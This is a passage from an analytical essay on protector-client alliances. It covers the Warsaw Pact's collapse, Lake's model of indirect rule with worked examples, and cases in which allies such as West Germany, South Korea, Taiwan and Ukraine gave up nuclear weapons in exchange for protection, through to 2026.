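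The two sides were partly measuring different things. Marrese and Vaňous measured what the Soviet Union gave up by not selling its oil elsewhere, and they were probably right that this cost was large by 1980, even if their exact figure was too high. Holzman asked what Eastern Europe gained, which may have been very little. Valerie Bunce's *Empire Strikes Back* (1985) traces how the bloc changed from a Soviet asset into a liability, and partly blames Western loans and recessions that strained the client economies. A protector has a reason to reduce its commitments when their benefit declines, but the Soviet Union did not give up the use of force until 1989.

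### The end of the threat, 1989–1991

Suppose a client would gain 3 units by defying its protector if the protector did not invade, and lose 17 if it did. With a chance of invasion *p*, the expected gain is 3(1 − *p*) − 17*p*, or 3 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 15 percent. At 30 percent the client expects to lose 3 units and obeys, while at 5 percent it expects to gain 2. A protector that rarely invades can therefore hold a bloc together as long as its clients think invasion is more likely than it is. If one client defies it and is not invaded, the others will lower their estimates, and several may break away at once.

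Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in March 1985, at first meant to strengthen the alliance. That April its leaders renewed the treaty, which had run for its initial twenty years and an automatic extension of ten. Their signatures made the pact look secure but were poor evidence of consent. By early 1989 Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and improve relations with the West, and putting down another revolt would have harmed both efforts.

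In January 1989 an aide, Vadim Zagladin, warned Gorbachev that old promises of military help to allied governments might force him to act. Gorbachev ordered a review. In a memorandum of 25 March, the foreign minister, the defence minister and another senior official concluded that the alliance's treaties required help only against an outside attack, not against unrest at home. The Politburo accepted this in secret and did not tell the East European leaders, for fear of demoralising them. *In Search of Sovereignty* (Kemp-Welch, 2016) also dates the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine to that spring, rather than to the decision to stay out of Poland in 1981.

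The first clear test came in August 1989, when Solidarity prepared to form a government in Poland. Ceaușescu, who had condemned the invasion of 1968, now asked the other members to send troops to prevent this. Moscow refused. Over the next few months, crowds in one country after another discovered that Soviet soldiers would stay in their barracks. By the end of the year, the communist governments of East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had fallen or lost their grip on power. The Soviet Union still had several hundred thousand troops in the region, but people no longer expected it to use them.

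These events fit the view that fear had held the bloc together, but they are not a clean test of it. The danger from NATO also seemed to be fading, which made Soviet protection worth less. And the governments that wanted to leave were new. Most of the communist leaders they had replaced had valued Soviet protection, mainly against their own people. East Germany's Erich Honecker, whose government depended on Moscow for its survival, was aghast to learn that Moscow might not protect it. The new policy abandoned rulers like him, and for many of their citizens it removed the main obstacle to changing the government.

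Not all of the new governments tried to leave immediately. Some officials in Hungary and Czechoslovakia first hoped for a European security organisation that would replace both alliances. Poland was unsure whether a united Germany would accept its western border, which gave it a reason to keep its tie to the Soviet Union a little longer. In January 1991 Soviet forces attacked protesters in Lithuania and Latvia. Within days Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland threatened to withdraw unless Moscow agreed to dismantle the alliance's military structures. The members abolished what remained of the pact on 1 July.

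Moscow then tried to keep part of the old arrangement by agreement. In the spring of 1991 it offered its former clients new treaties in which they would promise not to join an alliance directed against it, a restriction much like American strategic denial in the Pacific. The terms were milder than those of the Brezhnev years, but Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland were now free to reject them and did. Romania accepted similar wording but insisted that it did not apply to NATO.

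Scholars disagree about how much of this Moscow caused. Kramer sees the decision of March 1989 as the turning point and holds that Gorbachev never intended the pact to end. The Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance* introduces four reviews of Kramer's book. Una Bergmane gives more weight to the choices of Central European governments, and Michael De Groot to the debt and economic weakness that left Moscow with fewer options. These explanations concern different stages of the collapse. Economic trouble helps to explain why Gorbachev changed policy, and his policy explains why nobody stopped the revolutions. The new governments then decided their own course, although Gorbachev had hoped they would stay in the pact.

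### France's departure from NATO's command

France, a client in the rival alliance, had already tested it in this way. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told Washington that France would take its forces out of NATO's integrated military command. He gave foreign troops and headquarters until April 1967 to leave France. President Lyndon Johnson objected but told his officials not to retaliate. Tens of thousands of American personnel left, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. France remained a party to the treaty, arranged for its forces to fight beside NATO's in a war, and rejoined the command in 2009.

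Both treaties barred members from leaving, NATO's until 1969 and the Warsaw Pact's until 1975, so the law does not explain the difference. De Gaulle got round this by leaving only NATO's command, which the members had created after signing the treaty. Nagy could probably not have saved his government the same way, since the Soviet leaders objected above all to what he was doing in Hungary.

France's departure is good evidence that the United States was not holding it in the command by force, but much weaker evidence about the other members. France had tested its own nuclear weapon in 1960, and West Germany stood between it and the Soviet army, so the United States could hardly defend the rest of Western Europe without also protecting France. France therefore gave up little by leaving. West Germany depended on American troops for its survival, so leaving would have been far more dangerous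 for it. It may have stayed out of agreement, need or both.

One peaceful exit does not prove that an alliance rests on consent, since Albania left the Warsaw Pact without being invaded. Romania stayed in the Pact but kept its army under national command, as France did in NATO. The two alliances differed more in how they treated political change within member states. After Portugal's 1974 revolution, communists entered its government. The other NATO members excluded Portugal from their nuclear planning for a time, but they did not invade.

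A request to join an alliance can be better evidence of consent than a decision to stay in one. In the early 1990s, East European governments lobbied hard to enter NATO, while the United States and other members were at first reluctant to admit them. The East European governments wanted to join partly because they feared Russia, so they were not choosing from a position of safety. But the United States had not created that fear to make them join, and they knew from the Warsaw Pact what a coerced alliance was like.

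## Ruling through client governments

Most of the governments that lobbied to join NATO in the 1990s had won free elections. Erich Honecker's government in East Germany never had, yet it valued Soviet protection at least as much as those governments valued American protection. In both cases, the client state agreed to its alliance only in the sense that its government did, and a government's decision may leave other people in the country worse off.

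Theories that treat the client as a single actor miss this. McCormack (2015), in *Protection from Themselves*, argues that even benefits a whole country supposedly shares, such as open trade or a smaller defence budget, help some groups and hurt others. In the mid-1970s the United States gave Indonesia more than $40 million a year in military aid and was in effect its only foreign source of arms. When Indonesian officers wanted ASEAN to take on joint defence, the foreign minister, Adam Malik, stopped the plan because of how donors, and especially the American Congress, would view it. McCormack concludes that civilians used the country's dependence to restrain the army, the very group that received the weapons. (The president, Suharto, was himself a general, so the two sides were less distinct than this suggests.)

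### Lake's model of indirect rule

In Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024), a faction inside the client state adopts policies that the protector prefers, and in return the protector supports the faction against its domestic rivals. Lake argues that this is more likely when governance costs are low or when the protector has large *specific assets* at risk, meaning interests it could not easily replace elsewhere, such as a canal.

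*How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020) gives a compact version of the model. Policy is a point *x* on a line from 0 to 1. The opposition wants 0, the protector wants 1, and the allied faction wants some point *a* in between. The protector values a policy at *σx*, where *σ* stands for the assets the protector has at risk.

Without help, the faction moves policy to *λπ*, where *π* is its own effort and *λ* is its leader's competence. If the protector spends *γ* on support, policy moves to *λ*(*π* + *γ*). Part of that spending helps the faction suppress the opposition, and the rest pays for further concessions. The protector can also go to war, which is worth the probability of victory times *σ*, minus the cost of fighting.

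Suppose *σ* is 5, the faction's effort is 0.4, its leader's competence is 1, and the faction wants policy at 0.6. Without support, it achieves 0.4, which is worth 2 to the protector. Foreign support costing 0.3 moves policy to 0.7, which is worth 3.5 to the protector, or 3.2 after the cost. The faction is now 0.1 from the policy it wants instead of 0.2. The opposition is 0.7 from what it wants instead of 0.4, a loss that would not appear in a treaty between the two governments.

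Each unit of support costs the protector 1 and returns *σλ*, so support is worthwhile only if *σλ* exceeds 1. If the protector had only 0.5 in assets at risk, it would give the faction no support. The leader's competence matters for the same reason. The table also includes a war that the protector would have an 80 percent chance of winning, at a cost of 2.2.

| Protector's choice | Payoff with a competent leader | Payoff with a leader half as competent |
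| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the client alone | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Support the faction | 3.2 | 1.45 |
| Fight | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The protector does best by supporting the faction if its leader is competent. If the faction has the weaker leader, the protector would rather fight, unless it can install a better one for less than 1.4. A client leader therefore has to satisfy the protector and also govern well.

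### Three regions

Lake applies the model to the Caribbean and Central America in the early twentieth century, Western Europe after 1945, and the Arab Middle East in recent decades. His ratings are from 2020, and those for the Middle East are tentative.

| | Caribbean Basin, 1898–1932 | Western Europe, 1945–55 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faction's agreement with Washington | Moderate | High | Low |
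| Faction's power at home | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Leader's competence | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Governance costs | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing the leader | Low | High | Moderate |
| Cost of war to the United States | Low | High | Moderate |

The model predicts indirect rule in the Caribbean Basin, with frequent changes of leader and occasional military force. Lake's example is Adolfo Díaz, president of Nicaragua from 1911 to 1917 and from 1926 to 1929. When rebels rose against him in 1912, Díaz asked for American troops, and more than 2,000 marines and sailors helped defeat the rebellion.

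Lake contrasts Díaz with Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor from 1949 to 1963. Adenauer also tied his country to Washington, but in 1957 his Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won just over half the vote. Lake attributes the difference to the size of the allied group. A large group can carry out the protector's policy and still win elections, but a small one can do so only by shutting out everyone else, so indirect rule through it will be autocratic.

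Lake's earlier article *Legitimating Power* (2013) argues that a foreign hierarchy can coexist with democracy if either the gains are large or the client's people already want roughly what the United States wants. Western Europe met both conditions. Most voters there feared the Soviet Union, and McCormack points out that Marshall Plan aid reached many groups besides the governments. In Central America the gains were small and the typical citizen wanted different policies, so hierarchy required autocracy, and the governing elite kept most of the benefits. Lake found a similar pattern in the Middle East, where Washington backed sympathetic authoritarian rulers.

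People who lose from such an arrangement have reason to resent the protector as well as their own government. In a review of the book, Fordham finds that this helps to explain both anti-American feeling in officially allied countries and the United States' half-hearted promotion of democracy. A free election in such a country could bring the opposition to power. But Fordham also notes that resistance took very different forms in different cases, which suggests that other processes were at work.

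Western Europe is the least certain of the three cases of indirect rule. In Lake's model, a protector need not intervene when a faction agrees with it, has power at home and has a competent leader, and he rates Western Europe high on all three. Adenauer might have followed much the same policy without American support. Lake says that indirect rule through a large group "appears 'voluntary'", so it would look the same as an alliance that really is voluntary.

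To show that a protector ruled through a client government, one needs evidence that its support changed who governed or what they did. Italy's 1948 election provides some evidence. The CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats and other centrist parties against an alliance of communists and socialists, but the Christian Democrats won so easily that the money may not have decided the result.

### Leaders who need outside help

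Savage considers the question from the client leader's side. In the early 1990s a coalition of warlords put Eduard Shevardnadze in power in Georgia. Supporters of the ousted president then rose against him. Russia offered to help if he accepted Russian bases, joined the Commonwealth of Independent States (a Moscow-led grouping of former Soviet republics) and allowed Moscow more influence over his government. He agreed, and Russian forces helped defeat the rebels. Russia also kept supporting separatists in two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Shevardnadze stayed in office, but Georgia did not regain either region.

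Savage argues that leaders surrender sovereignty most readily where holding power is the main way to get rich. Leaders who lose office there also lose their income, so they will give up more to stay in power. This also helps explain why clients of similar strength behave differently. Russia has always been far stronger than Georgia, yet some Georgian leaders submitted and others resisted. Savage adds that the two costs in Lake's contracting theory, opportunism and control, both depend largely on what people in the client state want.

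A protector can also encourage a challenge to a government it dislikes. McCormack argues that it does this by promising aid if a friendlier group takes power. Suppose office is worth 10 to whoever holds it, and a rival group has an even chance of seizing it by force but would lose 2 in the fight either way. Fighting is worth 3 to the rivals, so the incumbents can keep the peace by giving them 3. If a foreign power promises the rivals 16 more once they are in office, fighting is worth 11, more than the incumbents can offer.

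But if the country's institutions would force the new rulers to share half the foreign aid with their opponents, fighting is worth only 7, and the incumbents can again afford to buy peace. McCormack therefore expects protectors to manage to buy changes of government mainly in fairly autocratic countries, and sees this as one reason the United States had so many undemocratic allies during the Cold War.

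Threats can have the opposite effect and keep a hostile group from seeking power. If the group expects the protector to make it abandon its main goals once in office, it has little to gain from winning. McCormack finds that the United States gave less aid to countries over which it had a greater coercive advantage, which is consistent with threats partly replacing payment. The absence of serious opposition to the alliance in a client state may therefore mean that the public is content or that opponents have given up.

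### Intermediaries and the origins of loyalty

In Lake's model the protector simply finds a faction with suitable views, but it also has to know which local people can deliver what they promise. MacDonald, in *Embedded authority* (2017), argues that control between states depends less on written rules than on informal practices and manipulation, and that a protector shares authority with local intermediaries. The protector's position in a network of relationships determines whom it can use. It needs *access* to people with local influence, and it gains from *brokerage*, the advantage of standing between groups that have no direct tie.

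British India had both kinds of relationship. The East India Company's treaties with many Indian princes let them deal with other states only through the Company, which also kept a British official, the resident, at their courts. The United States had a milder form of the same advantage in its hub-and-spoke alliances in Asia. A local family or general can also be a broker, and a protector that knows a country only through that broker will find it hard to judge the broker's rivals or to notice that the public has turned against the arrangement.

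In the Philippines, an intermediary class outlasted the power it first served. According to McCormack, after the United States took the islands from Spain, it worked with the same landowners and Western-educated professionals who had made Spanish rule possible. It also limited the vote to them. When these allies lost the legislative elections of 1907, the American deputy governor made sure that the winning party's first act recognised the supremacy of American law. After independence, the United States backed the dictator Ferdinand Marcos.

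A protector can also find intermediaries within a state. Savage shows that Russia built its influence in Georgia by bargaining with the central government and the separatists at the same time. Russian protection gave the Abkhaz and Ossetian leaders more autonomy than they would have had under Georgian rule, although they gave Moscow some control over the territory.

In East Germany, the protector had helped to create the government that wanted its protection. Soviet occupiers put the ruling party in power, and Soviet troops crushed an uprising against it in 1953. In *Hierarchy under anarchy*, Wendt and Friedheim (1995) use the case to criticise the common assumptions that one sovereign state cannot have authority over another and that every state determines its own interests. East Germany's leaders sincerely wanted Soviet troops in the country, but they would probably not have been in power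 without them, so their wish is weak evidence that the country gained from the alliance.

Zürn (2025), in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, makes a related criticism of Lake, arguing that his focus on actors and their preferences plays down where those preferences came from. The criticism applies to West Germany as well, since the Western occupiers had licensed the parties that competed in its first national election. However, West Germans could vote Adenauer's party out of office, while East Germans could not vote out Honecker's.

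### When the government falls

A protector can keep an unpopular government in power for a long time, but the alliance then depends on that government. Suppose the protector's support cuts the government's risk of losing power from 10 percent a year to 4. The government then has about a 66 percent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 35 percent for a democratic government that faces the full 10 percent risk. Suppose also that only one in five successors to the unpopular government would keep the alliance, compared with nine in ten in the democracy. Counting only the first change of government, the alliance has a 73 percent chance of lasting the decade with the unpopular government's country and a 93 percent chance with the democracy.

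West Germany's Social Democrats opposed Adenauer when he took the country into NATO in 1955, but they accepted the alliance in 1960 and kept it when they won the chancellorship in 1969. By contrast, Iran's alliance with the United States ended with the shah, whom Washington and London had helped restore to full power in 1953. The revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 treated the alliance as part of his rule. In Georgia, mass protests forced Shevardnadze out in 2003. His successor sought NATO membership and got Russia to close its bases outside the separatist regions, and Georgia and Russia fought a war in 2008.

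Some new governments keep their predecessor's protector. After Hosni Mubarak fell in Egypt in 2011, the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, kept the peace treaty with Israel, and American military aid continued. The army, which received that aid, stayed in place through the change of president and removed Morsi in 2013. A protector's tie to an army may therefore outlast its tie to a ruler, though it is no more democratic.

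If the protector expects to lose influence over the new government, it may use force to save what it valued most. Savage interprets Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea this way. Protesters had driven out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, who in 2010 had extended Russia's lease on its naval base at Sevastopol in return for cheaper gas. The seizure preserved the base but made it much harder for any later Ukrainian government to cooperate with Moscow.

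The protector may also choose to leave, and the groups it held back may then try to take power. American marines withdrew from Nicaragua in August 1925, a coup followed within months, and by 1926 the country was in a civil war and the marines had returned. McCormack finds more generally that when a hierarchy ends, governments lose the security it gave them, which creates incentives for civil conflict. Georgia in the early 1990s fits this pattern, but Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had been in the same bloc, do not. Their communist rulers negotiated or resigned, and the oppositions that replaced them had broad public support. In Georgia, several armed groups were competing for power, and some could still get help from Moscow.

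## Giving up nuclear weapons in return for protection

A protector may want its client to stay out of one area of technology altogether. From the 1950s, the United States asked many of its allies to do without nuclear weapons, which several of them could have built. In return, it promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, and often offered civilian nuclear technology as well. Strategists call the promise of defense *extended deterrence*, or the nuclear umbrella. This arrangement is the closest precedent for giving up a technology in exchange for protection.

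Clients could keep most of their nuclear industry, because only part of it produces material that can be used directly in a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. An *enrichment* plant can raise the share to either level. The other bomb material, plutonium, forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a *reprocessing* plant separates it from the spent fuel. A country that buys its fuel abroad and stores its spent fuel needs neither kind of plant, so American negotiators concentrated on these two.

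President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing to share civilian nuclear technology led to the American programme Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began inspecting such technology a few years later. A country that wants American reactors or fuel must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The agreement gives the US government a say over what happens to the material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, or *safeguards*. The treaty does not oblige anyone to defend them, so they still need an ally for protection.

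### West Germany

West Germany promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) traces its later interest in them to fears of an American withdrawal. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer warned Washington that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. By the end of 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons, which the wording of the 1954 promise allowed as long as the work took place outside West Germany. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in France in 1958.

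West Germany did not start another weapons programme, but it built a large civilian nuclear industry and avoided ruling out a bomb. According to a 1970 estimate, its power reactors would produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year within several years.

The United States first tried to satisfy West Germany with a share in a jointly crewed NATO nuclear force. When the other allies and the Soviet bloc objected, it offered West Germany a seat on a consultative planning group instead and pressed it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In February 1968 the American national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Rainer Barzel, who led the governing party in parliament, that West Germany would break up the alliance and might be destroyed if it had its own nuclear weapons.

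Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from the West German case that a guarantee may not be enough, and that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon a client militarily. Lanoszka doubts that the threat was decisive. Bonn had already given up the idea of having its own arsenal, and Barzel apparently left the warning out of his report to the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger. West Germany did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until November 1969, after Willy Brandt had replaced Kiesinger. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, where governments treated the signature as a test of good faith.

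West Germany also obtained better terms. Inspectors from EURATOM, the European nuclear agency, would apply the IAEA's controls, which eased German fears of industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors. The treaty would run for 25 years at first, and West Germany kept its right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

Lanoszka is probably right that no single threat made West Germany sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr warned in 1968 that refusing would strain relations with "our protector, the United States", and Kiesinger said that in the end one could do nothing against a superpower. A client this dependent on its protector can feel pressure without an explicit threat, so Gerzhoy and Lanoszka disagree partly about what counts as coercion.

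### South Korea

South Korea's nuclear programme also followed an American troop withdrawal. In 1970 President Nixon decided to remove one of the two American divisions in the country, which would cut the force from about 61,000 to 40,000. That year President Park Chung-hee set up two agencies to study weapons, and in 1972 they began a nuclear programme called Project 890. By 1974 South Korea had contracted a French company to design a reprocessing plant and a Belgian company for fuel facilities, and it was acquiring a Canadian reactor well suited to making plutonium. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country had not changed, so Park was evidently reacting to the loss of the soldiers.

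American officials discovered the programme in late 1974. They threatened to block the American loans that South Korea needed for its second nuclear power plant, and pressed France, Belgium and Canada to stop helping. According to a British ambassador's note, the American ambassador was ready to tell Park that Washington would end all economic aid and take its nuclear weapons out of Korea. Lanoszka found no document in which Washington clearly threatened to end the alliance, though several officials later recalled something close to such a threat.

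Park ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant. President Ford had meanwhile promised him that American troops would stay, so South Korea received reassurance along with the threats. Two years later President Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground troops. South Korean ministers began to talk openly about a nuclear option, and a 1978 CIA report found that some officials in the nuclear research community wanted to keep that option open. Carter dropped the withdrawal plan. In the early 1980s South Korean scientists still carried out secret plutonium experiments, which Seoul did not acknowledge until 2004.

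### Taiwan

Taiwan began its programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. Canada sold it a heavy-water reactor and 25 tonnes of uranium fuel, enough to produce at least 10 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. Taiwan built a small reprocessing laboratory and tried to buy a full plant from a West German company, until the US government persuaded the West German government to stop the sale.

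Taiwanese ministers repeatedly promised not to build a bomb, but American officials kept finding reasons to doubt them. Under Carter, inspectors discovered openings in the Canadian reactor that safeguards did not cover. Washington then demanded that Taiwan place all its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States, end any work that could lead to weapons material and hand over its plutonium. Taiwan gave in, but in 1978 American officials discovered a secret enrichment programme and shut that down too.

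In the 1980s Taiwan resumed reprocessing work. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear institute, was working for American intelligence and revealed the project when he defected. The United States and the IAEA closed the new facility, and Washington forced Taiwan to shut the reactor by threatening to stop supplies of heavy water.

By then the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, so it was no longer offering a formal guarantee in exchange for restraint. Taiwan gave up the programme mainly because it relied on American supplies and goodwill.

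### Why threats worked better in some cases

| Client | What it was building | What Washington threatened | What the client conceded | Who checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany | A joint bomb project in 1957–58, then a large civilian industry | Damage to the alliance | NPT signature in 1969, keeping enrichment and reprocessing | EURATOM and the IAEA |
| South Korea | A bomb design and a reprocessing plant | Loss of reactor loans, aid and American nuclear weapons | NPT ratification in 1975 and no reprocessing plant | The IAEA and American intelligence |
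| Taiwan | Plutonium facilities and a secret enrichment programme | Loss of nuclear supplies | Its plutonium, its fuel facilities and finally its reactor | The IAEA and an American informant |

Lanoszka argues that deterring an ally from starting a nuclear weapons programme is easier than making it stop one. An ally usually starts a programme because it doubts the protector's guarantee, and threatening to withdraw the guarantee deepens that doubt. Economic and technological threats work better if the ally depends on the protector for money, fuel or machines.

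Suppose a bomb would add 4 units to a client's security and its protector's help would add 10. If the client thinks help is 90 percent likely to come, the guarantee is worth 9 units, so the threat of losing it should stop the programme. If the client thinks help is only 30 percent likely, the guarantee is worth 3 units, and the client keeps building. Losing reactor loans worth another 2 units as well would bring the total loss to 5, and the bomb would no longer be worthwhile.

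South Korea borrowed heavily from the United States and needed nuclear power for its growing industry, so it gave in to American pressure within about a year. West Germany was rich and growing richer. The United States pressed it throughout the 1960s to pay for American troops, and in the first year of one agreement it paid only $267 million of $1.14 billion. The Americans could threaten to withdraw their soldiers, but withdrawing them would have weakened America's own defence against the Soviet Union.

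Japan also had an American guarantee, but it gave priority to enrichment technology as the United States pulled back from Vietnam. It did not ratify the NPT until 1976, and it kept the ability to enrich and reprocess under safeguards. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha 2017) classes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as clients that moved some way towards nuclear weapons despite American protection. Australia, another American ally, pursued a weapons option in the 1960s. A new Labor government gave it up and ratified the NPT in 1973, mainly for domestic reasons.

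### What the statistics show

Simple counts make American guarantees look ineffective. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of the United States' fourteen NATO allies had at least considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven Warsaw Pact members.

But guarantees, like American troops, do not go to countries at random. In a hypothetical world of 200 states, 100 have dangerous neighbours and 100 do not. A protector gives guarantees to 80 of the endangered states and 20 of the safe ones. Safe states never seek a bomb, while 40 percent of endangered states seek one without a guarantee and 20 percent with one. Sixteen of the 100 guaranteed states will seek a bomb, compared with eight of the 100 others, even though a guarantee halves the risk for endangered states.

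The bias can also make guarantees seem to work better than they do, if a protector offers them only to states that have already renounced nuclear weapons. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a weapons programme may itself lead a protector to offer a stronger guarantee. Researchers can control for threats and rivalries, but not easily for a protector's private promises.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) compared many countries statistically and studied South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduce a recipient's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* distinguished between alliances, nuclear weapons based abroad and troops based abroad. According to Lanoszka, Reiter found that troops strengthen an alliance commitment and help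 to curb proliferation. Lanoszka adds that other statistical studies disagree, and that one test of many possible explanations for proliferation found only a weak correlation with alliances. On balance, guarantees probably help, but less reliably than American policy has often assumed.

Sanctions are similarly difficult to study. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that, since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. States that fear sanctions don't start programmes, so the United States mainly sanctions states that are willing to endure them. Counting only the sanctions it imposed would therefore miss most of their success. One reviewer in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book found the argument convincing for the period from the mid-1970s on.

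Lanoszka objects that Washington put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned from it. This objection weakens Miller's account of the 1970s cases more than his account of later decades, when American law specified the penalties. Both scholars agree that pressure works better before a programme begins.

### Whether civilian technology helps or harms

The civilian nuclear help offered as part of the bargain may have made weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Civilian projects train physicists and engineers, and some of the equipment can also be used to make weapons. India,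 for example, used a Canadian research reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, replies that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been more likely than other states to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract monitoring that can reveal secret work, and that they give the country more to lose from sanctions.

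Miller and Fuhrmann measure different things, since a state can receive nuclear assistance without building power stations. Causation may also be reversed in Fuhrmann's data if governments that already want a bomb seek out civilian help. South Korea's history supports both views. The country's first research reactor, supplied through Atoms for Peace, was of no use for weapons, but the French and Canadian technology it later sought would have been very useful. South Korea needed American loans to build power stations, which then gave Washington the means to stop it. A protector that supplies reactors and fuel but not enrichment or reprocessing therefore gains leverage at fairly low risk.

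### Britain, France and Ukraine

Britain and France built their own weapons despite being American allies. Britain had helped with the wartime bomb project, but in 1946 Congress made it illegal to share nuclear secrets with any country. British leaders wanted to deter an attack without relying on others, and thought a great power should have the bomb. Britain tested one in 1952. It later depended on American missiles, which gave Washington some leverage. In the 1960s senior American officials suggested using Britain's economic weakness to end its programme, but President Johnson wanted British help elsewhere and declined.

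In 1959, the year before France's first nuclear test, de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether later presidents would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. The United States had little it could withhold from France, because the French economy was growing about twice as fast as Britain's and France did not build its nuclear force around American missiles.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling and a political promise. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain undertook to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments,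 and to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to defend it with their own forces.

The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops to fight.

Russia broke its promise, but the United States and Britain had never given Ukraine an alliance guarantee. American officials had chosen the word "assurances" to avoid giving one. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well such guarantees work, but it does show the danger of exchanging a physical asset for a promise. Ukraine handed over its warheads within two years and could not get them back, while the promise had to hold indefinitely. Ukraine might not have been able to use the weapons anyway, since it would have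 had to replace Moscow's launch controls and then maintain the arsenal at great expense.

### South Korea's renewed debate

South Korea has reopened the question of whether to forgo nuclear weapons in return for American protection. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes how President Yoon Suk-yeol took up an idea long popular among conservatives in 2023, when he spoke publicly about the country's ability to build nuclear weapons. In the Washington Declaration that April, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The debate cooled, but North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection helped keep it going. CSIS's *Why Trump's Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* warns that plans to withdraw troops could again lead allies to start or restart weapons programmes.

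The official talks between South Korea and the United States concern nuclear fuel and submarines, not weapons. When the two countries negotiated their 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, South Korea sought advance consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung agreed at a summit in October 2025 to work towards wider rights. Formal negotiations on carrying out the summit agreements, which also cover nuclear-powered submarines, opened in June 2026 (Park Ji-won 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July they were moving more slowly than expected, according to Yoo Shin-mo (2026), a diplomatic correspondent for the Korean outlet Newspim. In September, the two governments were still discussing changes to the 123 agreement (The Korea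 Times 2026, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*).

On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment there after a two-year joint study. The next day, Trump made the deal conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the United States was offering Saudi Arabia something it had long denied South Korea, a close ally. The deal gave Saudi Arabia only the possibility of enrichment, but it made it harder for the United States to defend its refusal to South Korea as a general rule.

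South Korea has more bargaining power than it did in 1975. An American official said in October that Korean companies were "almost mandatory" partners in expanding nuclear power, according to *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park Ji-won, 2026). The official also said that the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. A larger American supply of enriched uranium would weaken Seoul's commercial case for its own enrichment plant, but not its wish to depend less on others.

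Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). A South Korean enrichment plant could fuel power stations under full inspection and still shorten the time the country would need to build a bomb. American negotiators therefore have to consider what a later government in Seoul might do, as well as what the present one intends.

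### What made the bargain checkable

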